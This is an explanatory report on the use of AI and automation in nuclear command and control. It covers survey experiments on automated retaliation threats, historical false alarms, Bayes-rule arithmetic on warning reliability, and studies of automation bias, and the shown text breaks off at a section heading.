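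In three survey experiments in Britain, Schwartz and Horowitz had participants read about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was on.

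The first survey, in September 2023, polled 800 members of the public, with about 400 reading each version. The second, in February 2024, polled about 1,060. It dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike. The third, in October 2024, used the second survey's wording with 117 members of parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

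| Sample | Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened | Support for intervening anyway | Fear of a launch even if NATO held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament | About 39 per cent either way | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

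In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. That is roughly 80 people against 44. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported intervening, so the threat was far from irresistible. (The magazine article gives the effect on the public's belief in the threat as "over 13" points, slightly more than the paper's figure for the first survey.)

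The result for members of parliament is harder to interpret. The nine-percentage-point gap amounts to only about ten or eleven people out of 117. If automation made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the evidence is decent but not strong. Automation also made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely, which is odd.

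Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and backed down to avoid the worst case. This explanation works only if the politicians gave extra weight to the worst case, because the average danger is the same if their estimates became less certain but kept the same average. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that an unprecedented machine would give politicians a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

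An earlier draft of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), also reports results for a vaguer threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague threat, 38.5 per cent after the explicit one and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Most of that small rise came from making the threat explicit.

The experiment probably shows automation at its most persuasive, because participants were told as a fact that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its opponents of this. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that states have a reason to bluff and are very unlikely to share the computer code that would prove their claim. The steering-wheel comparison also has a basic difficulty, because a leader who can switch the system off again hasn't given up control, while with a system the leader can't switch off,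 a false alarm could start the war that the threat was supposed to avoid.

### Why leaders might refuse

P. W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch. His 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, gives technical, political and military reasons.

The technical objections are the lack of real attacks to train on and the risk that an enemy could feed the system false information. These are good reasons to distrust a system that has learned from data what an attack looks like. They are weaker against a system like Perimeter, which needs no training data because engineers wrote its rules. To deceive it, an intruder would have to cut communications, which might be fairly easy, and also convincingly imitate a nuclear explosion, which would be much harder.

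Singer argues on political grounds that leaders don't give away the most important decision of their lives. Elected leaders would face a public outcry, and authoritarian ones are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. The American and Chinese governments have both promised to keep the decision under human control, and Singer thinks the promises came easily because neither leader would have considered anything else.

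The Soviet case complicates Singer's argument. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Blair calls tight central control a core value of Russian political and military culture. The Soviet Union still built Perimeter, and this value may have been one of the reasons. Leaders who wanted retaliation after their deaths had to trust either their generals in advance or a system that stayed off until they activated it. With the system, they gave up no power while they were alive. Singer's argument is therefore strong against a machine that overrules a living leader, but much weaker against one that acts after the leader is dead.

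Singer's military argument is that armed forces want AI for fast-moving conventional battles, where it can help them find thousands of moving targets. Nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners choose them in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about the military's priorities, but a government would probably not publicly request proposals for automating its nuclear launches.

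### When a state fears losing its leaders

A state has the strongest incentive to automate if it expects a first strike to kill its leaders and has no other reliable way to retaliate. Such a state might accept the risk of a wrongful launch. Suppose an automated system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching wrongly during a crisis, and the state considers a wrongful launch as bad as suffering a first strike. Switching the system on is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a first strike by more than 0.1 percentage points.

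| Leaders' estimate of the chance of a first strike | What the system must achieve to be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01 per cent) | Impossible, even if it deters every attack |
| 1 in 100 (1 per cent) | Cut the chance to below 0.9 per cent |
| 1 in 20 (5 per cent) | Cut the chance to below 4.9 per cent |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the people abroad whom a mistaken launch would kill. But frightened leaders need only a small benefit to justify the system to themselves. They are most frightened in a crisis, when Blair expected Perimeter to be more likely to launch by mistake.

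Russia may see itself in this position. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion among nuclear specialists, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, a Russian government newspaper, quoted two Western experts who linked the work at Kosvinsky Kamen to growing American capabilities and to the bunker-busting bombs the United States used in Iran. Podvig warns against seeing the work as a sign of paranoia, because any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

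North Korea's written policy comes closest to letting a machine decide. A law the country adopted in September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't mention a computer, and "automatic" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire. The ambiguity may be useful to North Korea, since an enemy planning to kill its leader would have to consider both possibilities.

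A state with this fear has alternatives to automation. It can put missiles on submarines or trucks, dig deeper bunkers, add more radio links, or let certain officers launch if the leaders die. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger retaliatory forces for this reason. Most of these options are expensive, and the last requires leaders to trust their officers. A poor state whose ruler fears a coup has the fewest alternatives and might find automation more attractive than Singer expects.

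## Where is AI used in nuclear command today?

American nuclear command already relies on software to detect missiles and combine sensor readings, but most public information suggests this software follows fixed rules. The Pentagon clearly wants to add machine learning but has disclosed very little about where it has done so. When Keating (2025) contacted Strategic Command for the Vox article *When it comes to nukes and AI*, the command referred him to the Department of Defense, which did not respond.

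The United States uses "classic AI", meaning fixed-rule software, in several parts of its nuclear forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and research groups. The United States is probably also exploring machine learning, but it is unclear whether it is considering generative AI, which produces text and images.

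Shanahan wrote a few months later that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. He probably meant newer systems that learn from data, since American warning systems have used fixed-rule software for decades.

| Function | In use, on the public record | Planned, tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Fixed-rule software that tracks missiles and combines sensor data | Machine learning to remove false tracks and link more sources |
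| Intelligence analysis | AI in conventional operations; no confirmed use in nuclear assessments | Earlier detection of changes in an opponent's forces |
| War planning | Nothing confirmed | Faster changes of target; damage assessment after a strike |
| Decision support for leaders | Nothing confirmed | Wargaming tools that model missions and an opponent's reactions |
| Communications | Nothing confirmed | Routing messages around jamming; verifying signals |
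| Cyber defence | Work under way, without public details | Software that defends networks by itself |
| Maintenance | Nothing confirmed | Predicting when equipment will fail |

### Early warning has long been partly automatic

Computers have filtered warning data since the 1950s. Hays's account begins with SAGE, an American air-defence network whose large computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. The first missile-warning radars removed clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites could identify the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust.

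Machine learning would replace some of those fixed rules. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with similar algorithms. News reports in September 2026 described a plan by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. None of this confirms that a machine-learning model now helps the warning teams decide whether the United States is under attack.

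Agahi describes two more possible uses. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, and it could look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Finding broken sensors seems easier, because engineers have plenty of normal readings to train the software on but no recordings of a nuclear attack. Even with perfect detection, people would still have to judge whether a launch is an attack. Agahi points out that this judgment depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack.

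The workshop participants considered early warning a low-stakes use of AI, while Hays puts automated threat assessment in his highest risk category. These views are compatible because the participants meant rule-based software that merges streams of data, and Hays means opaque models whose output could prompt a decision to launch on warning.

Merging data also creates a risk, because the warning system relies on infrared and radar readings being independent. If one model processes both, a flaw in the model could distort both, and apparent agreement between the sensors might come from a single error. Hays writes that fusion software must preserve corroboration from independent sensors.

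### What Strategic Command's leaders have said

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said it needed data scientists, and he saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". His wording suggests that most of the adoption had yet to happen. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* reports that Cotton had also argued that AI could help protect nuclear command systems.

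His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, gave more examples at a 2026 intelligence conference, reported in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst noticed them, and wargaming tools could quickly model missions for leaders. He thought the first country to make full and responsible use of AI would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". But he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, because programmes often fail to mature and agencies don't share their data.

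At Strategic Command's annual symposium, Correll listed AI integration alongside the modernisation of NC3, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. His listing them together doesn't establish that the Pentagon is putting AI into NC3.

Independent assessments also suggest slow progress. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points. In June, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two American analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat". The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp named one nuclear use that was still moving forward, the cyber security of NC3.

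### From target lists to spare parts

War planning is an obvious candidate for AI because much of it is matching weapons to targets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes "adaptive targeting", in which planners update and reorder targets as new intelligence arrives. Software might do this in minutes, while a staff takes much longer. The speed would matter most when a president asks for an option that hasn't been prepared. Hays adds that AI could help after a first strike by identifying which forces and radio links had survived.

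The workshop participants rated planning, targeting and decision support as higher-risk uses. A planning model needs a lot of data on geography, weapons and threats, and the participants wanted those data to come from established fact instead of theory. This is feasible for the location of a silo but much harder for a prediction of how an opponent will react to a strike, which the participants also listed among the riskier uses.

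The risk also depends on how much time people have to find a model's errors. Planners who consult a wargaming model in peacetime have months. Hays puts the same kind of advice in his highest category if leaders use it in a fast-moving crisis and treat its recommendations as authoritative.

In communications, AI could detect jamming and reroute messages faster than an operator. Hays rates this a medium risk because the new route might leave out a key decision-maker. The people still connected would then have more authority, though nobody had decided to give it to them.

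The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, is developing software agents that autonomously defend military networks against cyberattacks. Hays does not describe them as part of NC3.

Using AI for maintenance caused the least disagreement. Predicting when an antenna will fail has little direct effect on a decision to launch, and a technician can inspect the antenna before replacing it. The workshop participants thought this use of AI could even make the weapons safer.

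Much of NC3 is too old to run modern AI, which limits all of these plans. The participants saw this as a chance to decide where AI belongs before engineers finish designing the replacement systems. They knew of no government guidance or agreed measures for making that decision.

### Would AI give a president more time?

Supporters of AI in nuclear command mainly promise better information and more time. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast summarised their case by saying that AI can find a signal in noisy data faster than people can, identify threats, and offer the president a list of possible actions. Hays thinks clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more people.

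Blair's timetable gives a rough idea of how much time software could save. Satellites detect the missiles one minute after launch, and the warning teams report their confidence at minute four. If software cut those three minutes to one and every later step happened two minutes earlier, the president could start deliberating at minute eight instead of minute ten, and would have nine minutes to decide instead of seven.

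That is a useful gain, but no software can make the radars confirm the attack before minutes 10 to 15, because the missiles have to come into view first. The two extra minutes would therefore come before the president had any radar evidence, and a leader who felt rushed might use them to decide sooner.

The workshop participants similarly worried that AI analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster, and so shorten the time it was supposed to lengthen. They recommended comparing AI with other ways to gain time, including changes in doctrine, before adopting it. For example, a president who planned to absorb an attack and retaliate from submarines would have hours to decide without new software.

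### Where Shanahan would allow AI

Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, does not oppose military AI. He follows American doctrine in dividing nuclear command into five functions. He does not judge each one separately, but his recommendations cover most of them.

| Function | What it includes | Shanahan's position |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Training, deploying and maintaining the forces | AI can add clear value in related work such as warhead design, safety and security |
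| Planning | Writing and changing plans for nuclear use | Analysts should disclose any generative AI behind the options |
| Situation monitoring | Following forces, possible targets and world events | AI may improve warning, but language models are not reliable enough for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions |
| Decision-making | Assessing the situation and consulting | Leaders must know what part AI played in the advice they receive |
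| Force direction | Carrying out the decision | The decision to launch must remain human |

He accepts that AI could make nuclear forces more stable in some ways, for instance by helping to verify arms control agreements. But he thinks the dangers of much faster decisions or less human involvement in a launch probably outweigh the benefits.

He objects that language models are too brittle, skewed and opaque for this work. The models have improved a great deal since he wrote in September 2025, so the argument about brittleness may be weaker now. Opacity is still a problem, because an analyst who can't tell why a model reached a conclusion will struggle to explain it to a president during a crisis.

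### How conventional software reaches nuclear decisions

Shanahan worries most about AI outside the nuclear system. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. A government could keep AI out of every nuclear system and still base a nuclear decision on the output of AI in a conventional one.

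Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the main American project to connect conventional forces, aims to link the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services and to use AI to combine their data. The Air Force's part, the Advanced Battle Management System, is meant to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Hays writes that the Air Force system has no formal role in nuclear operations, but that NC3 modernisation has to align with the wider project, whose tools for detecting threats and sharing information would be directly useful to nuclear forces.

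Missile defence also connects AI to nuclear command. The Space Force's Space Systems Command is developing orbital interceptors and wants to demonstrate them by 2028. It says that missile-defence systems, new tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". These systems are defensive and carry no nuclear weapons, but a president warned of an attack would probably want their tracking data.

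AI can also influence a nuclear decision through an ordinary written report. Suppose a computer-vision model labels three vehicles in a satellite image as missile launchers. An analyst then reports that launchers have left their base. Another analyst combines this with news of a military exercise and concludes that the country is dispersing its nuclear forces. The president's briefing contains only that conclusion, so everyone in the room may be unaware that it began with a model's labels, which could be wrong.

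American forces already use such models on a large scale. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in surveillance images. The journalist Katrina Manson says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the United States used Maven on a larger scale in its 2026 campaign against Iran than in any earlier combat. The military reported hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and later more than 12,000 in all. Manson cautions that AI may not be the reason for these numbers. Still, officers who rely on such tools every day in a conventional war may expect to have them in a nuclear crisis, and may trust them just as much.

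Shanahan proposes mapping these connections in advance and telling senior leaders which are most likely to affect a nuclear decision and which are most dangerous. This would be a huge job, and he admits that no current model or simulation captures the whole system in a real crisis.

### Finding missiles before they fire

A "left of launch" operation tries to find and disable a missile before it takes off, through a cyber attack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher, whereas ordinary missile defence tries to hit the missile in flight. The name refers to a timeline that runs from left to right.

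The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the term "left of launch", which refers to attacks on missiles before they are launched, to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy. The memo presented such attacks as a cheaper and more sustainable addition to missile defence. The magazine credits the approach with disrupting North Korean missile tests under President Obama. In 2019, a Trump administration review made these attacks part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and protective measures such as hardening. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

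AI could help by searching satellite images for mobile launchers or by predicting when a country is about to fire. Rhombus Power, an American company with a $200 million Air Force contract for AI to support strategic decisions, reportedly tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 78 per cent were correct. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about, because anyone who predicts every day that a country won't fire a missile will usually be right. The New Republic infers that the technology could support left-of-launch operations, but does not show that the United States has used it to choose nuclear targets.

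The case for such operations is fairly strong if a hostile state is about to fire a missile at a city and nothing else can stop it. They are much less reliable for disarming a country. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. On average, two or three would survive. With a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would rise to about 61 per cent. Against a country with only ten launchers, a 95 per cent chance for each would give about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all.

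An attacker would have to be reckless to accept those odds. But the country under threat doesn't know the odds, and its leaders may fear that interceptors would stop the few missiles they had left after an attack. In a crisis, they would have a reason to fire before they lost their weapons, or to let more officers order a launch. This pressure is greatest on a country with few missiles, and an attack is also most likely to work against such a country.

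Shanahan makes a similar argument about submarines as well as mobile launchers. If AI could track both reliably, states would lose confidence in their ability to retaliate. He thinks the danger would be worse if they had also automated part of the launch process. A state might react to the tracking alone, before any attack, because it can't tell whether an opponent is collecting the data to defend itself or to strike first.

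Better tracking can also calm a crisis. Rhombus told Politico that it had once helped to ease a standoff between Pakistan and India, when its software picked up movements at Pakistani bases that India might have misread as preparations for a nuclear strike. This is the company's own account of its product, but the mechanism is plausible, because images that can show a launcher has moved can also show that it hasn't.

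### What is known about Russia and China

There is even less public evidence about Russian and Chinese AI in nuclear command. Hays forecasts that both countries will add increasingly sophisticated AI to their systems, but this isn't evidence of current use. Shanahan's finding that no nuclear state was known to intend direct integration also applies to Russia and China, though secret programmes might not appear in public evidence.

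There is better evidence that China is preparing to launch its nuclear weapons faster. In a December 2025 report summarised by the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon described Chinese progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. China had also test-fired several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which suggested it could launch many silo-based missiles rapidly. A faster launch gives China a reason to want automated warning, but neither these findings nor the procurement study that Singer cites in AI Frontiers shows that China uses AI for warning.

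For Russia, the best-documented automation is still Perimeter, which appears to follow fixed rules.

The workshop participants warned that governments may respond to such gaps by assuming the worst, for example that an opponent has connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. Shanahan also thinks that the mere belief that a state is adding AI or reducing human oversight could be destabilising. American secrecy creates the same problem for officials in Moscow and Beijing, who have to guess what Strategic Command means when it promises to "accelerate" decisions.

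## Would people catch a false warning that a machine had endorsed?

People have caught every publicly known false warning of a nuclear attack, mostly by comparing it with data from other sensors. It is less certain that they would catch one that an AI system had already judged to be real. By endorsing a false warning, such a system could cause a mistaken launch without forging an order. Experiments on how people treat a computer's advice give mixed results, but in the one closest to a nuclear alarm, nearly a third of the people who had learned to trust an AI system launched on its advice.

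### Five alarms and how they ended

| Date | Cause | Duration | How people caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Radar echoes from the Moon | Brief | Radar staff worked out the source |
| 9 November 1979 | Test software reached live warning displays | About 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip | 33 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
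| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds | 23 minutes | The duty officer doubted it, and radar showed nothing |
| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | Several minutes | Russian officers saw that it was flying away from Russia |

In 1960 a new American warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack from Siberia. Its alarm level meant a 99.9 per cent likelihood of attack, according to *Man and Machine* (2013). The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. Staff at the station realised this before NORAD had told the president, according to the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI's summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando.

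The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the 1979 alarm to software that simulated a Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers and which somehow moved onto the live displays. It calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the alert lasted six minutes, until satellite data failed to confirm any missiles.

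One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates them to June 1980.

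*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the 1980 alarm almost minute by minute from declassified documents. NORAD's computer constantly tested its lines to other command centers by sending messages that normally reported zero missiles. On 3 June, a chip worth less than 50 cents apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At 2:25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 a duty officer sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A minute later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, but false numbers kept appearing. By one account, a Pentagon screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

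At 2:49, when every command post reportedly believed that the data were wrong, the Pentagon's duty officer moved the emergency conference up a level. An airborne command post in the Pacific then took off. The last alert ended at 2:58. NORAD had recognised the error within about three minutes, but the response escalated over the next half an hour before it ended.

Podvig concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". The operators could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. He asks what would happen if the screen showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead. Calling NORAD might not settle whether the warning was real if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

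The 1983 alarm is the best known because so much depended on one man's judgement. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet warning bunker when the satellite system reported one American missile, and then four more, with its highest level of confidence. He put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent, according to *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Imbrie and Buchanan's book on AI and war. He then told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He could not be sure until 23 minutes after the alarm, when the missiles would have landed. He doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, and he knew the satellites were new. Physics Today notes that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, also showed nothing.

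Petrov's decision was brave, but it may not have prevented a nuclear war. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union planned mainly to absorb an attack before retaliating, a satellite warning alone would probably have led at most to the preliminary command that readied its forces. Imbrie and Buchanan, by contrast, assume that Soviet leaders would surely have launched.

In 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews.

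### How much a clean record can prove

People helped cause some of these alarms. They ran the test software in 1979 and failed to pass on Norway's notice in 1995. Three days after the first chip failure in 1980, the false missile warnings came back because NORAD had returned its computers to the faulty configuration to try to reproduce the error. Bomber crews started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

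People also caught all five alarms, but five successes are weak evidence of how often they would fail. If people caught only 55 per cent of serious false alarms, they would still catch five in a row about 5 per cent of the time. If they caught 90 per cent, they would do so 59 per cent of the time. The sample is also biased, because missing one of these alarms might have led to a nuclear war that left few historians to record the failure. Any list of false alarms that people can read today was therefore likely to contain only successes, however good or bad the safeguards were.

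American command centers held 1,500 to 2,000 missile conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, and staff judged that fewer than 100 a year involved potential threats to North America. NORAD said that computers or communications equipment also produced false information two or three times a year. This record shows that staff were good at dismissing routine signals, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle a convincing alarm during a crisis, which almost none of them had faced.

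After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more, but said "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible action. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was less confident. He argued, according to the National Security Archive, that the same faults could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. Relations were fairly calm in November 1979, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says this made people sceptical of that month's warning from the start.

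### RYAN and the fear of attack in 1983

A computer can also mislead leaders without sounding an alarm, by making them expect an attack. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to look for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. Officers abroad reported details such as the number of lights on in government ministries at night. A computer model combined many military, economic and political measures into an estimate of Soviet strength relative to that of the United States. A low score suggested that the United States might be tempted to attack.

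Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, later said that officers abroad sent in alarming reports they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as evidence. People who already feared an attack had also chosen what went into the KGB's computer model and what a low score meant, so the score was less objective than it looked.

Petrov's alarm came amid tension over new American missiles in Europe and an approaching NATO exercise, as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) describe in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts that NATO practised loading dummy warheads onto aircraft during that exercise, Able Archer, in November 1983. Soviet leaders couldn't tell that they were dummies and readied real weapons. American intelligence noticed, but an Air Force general, Leonard Perroots,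 recommended that the United States not respond in kind. The danger during Able Archer came from what each side expected of the other, not from a false sensor reading.

### How likely is an attack when the alarm sounds?

Expectations matter because an alarm can't be judged by the quality of the sensor alone. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. Suppose a warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day before the alarm, the chance after it is:

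0.999*p* ÷ (0.999*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

In quiet times, *p* might be 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days there would be about 100 attacks. The system would detect nearly all of them, but it would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real, even though the system is 99.9 per cent accurate in both senses.

Now suppose a crisis has raised *p* to 1 in 100. Ten million such days would bring 99,900 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so an alarm would mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack. The sensor and its reading are exactly the same as before. (All of these numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real chance of an attack on a given day.)

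An officer in 1960 who took "99.9 per cent" to be the chance of war may have made this mistake. A radar can measure how closely a signal resembles a missile, but not whether the Soviet Union had a reason to attack that morning. Petrov roughly followed the rule. He considered how unlikely a five-missile attack was, which brought his estimate well below the computer's.

The accuracy of the rule's result depends on the starting estimate. Leaders who wrongly put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, perhaps because of a programme like RYAN, will be 91 per cent sure of an alarm that is almost certainly false. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, since forces move and opponents jam or probe one another's systems. If false alarms came on 1 per cent of days, the 91 per cent would fall to about 50. An AI system that takes in political news as well as sensor data could make these effects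 harder to see, because its warning might already take the crisis into account. A president who then raised the estimate again because of the crisis would be counting it twice.

### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor can change these figures a great deal. In the table, it is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

| Chance of attack beforehand | First sensor gives an alarm | Second sensor shows nothing | Second sensor also gives an alarm |
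|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1% | 1 in 100,000 | About 91% |
| 1 in 100 | About 91% | 1 in 100 | About 99.99% |

If the second sensor shows nothing, people can dismiss the alarm, more or less as they did in 1979 and 1980. But an empty radar screen at minute four doesn't show that the alarm is false, because the missiles wouldn't be in view yet.

If both sensors give an alarm, the benefit depends on whether something could have fooled both. Suppose some of the false alarms have a shared cause that affects both sensors on the same day. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack beforehand, the figures are:

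| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Both sensors wrong on the same day | Chance of attack if both give an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 91% |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 91,000 | About 48% |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 9,900 | About 9% |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | About 1% |

If just one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, most of the certainty is lost. If every error is shared, the second sensor adds nothing. Officers who don't know about the common cause would see two systems agree and might still be 91 per cent sure.

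In 1980 the fault was in the messages that NORAD's computer sent to other command centers, not in the sensor data. Those centers could find the fault by comparing the messages with data they received directly from some of the satellites and radars. If software merged all the data and showed officers only its conclusion, they couldn't make that comparison. Comparing the conclusions of several AI systems wouldn't necessarily reveal an error either, because systems trained on the same simulated attacks could make the same mistakes.

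### Experiments on people and machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

The largest military experiment on this question, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In each real round they gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change it. The advice could be right or wrong, and it came at random from an AI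 system or a human analyst, either well tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The effect is modest, though, and changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

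Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 per cent of the time, and the cadets 3.9 per cent. Counting only rounds where the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, raises the estimates to 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

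This suggests that training helps, but a simpler explanation may be that more of the public were guessing and so had little reason to defend their answers. When practising, the public identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at the task probably doesn't explain all of it. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

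Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This suggests strong algorithm aversion, but the figure may be too high. The 702 people each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 easier rounds should have had it. The analysis includes 1,592, apparently because it also covers rounds in which people already had the right answer and kept it.

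Better evidence of aversion comes from serving personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI system used to choose targets. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel were reluctant to trust the system, especially when a strike would put many civilians at risk. They were less reluctant when it explained its recommendations.

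This is hard to reconcile with early reports from Gaza that Israeli operators approved targets suggested by the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong about how the operators worked, and that the results reflected the error rates commanders had decided to accept. People may also be more careful when researchers are watching. In either case, an individual's caution won't help much if the rules require them to accept the machine's output.

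### An experiment modelled on Petrov

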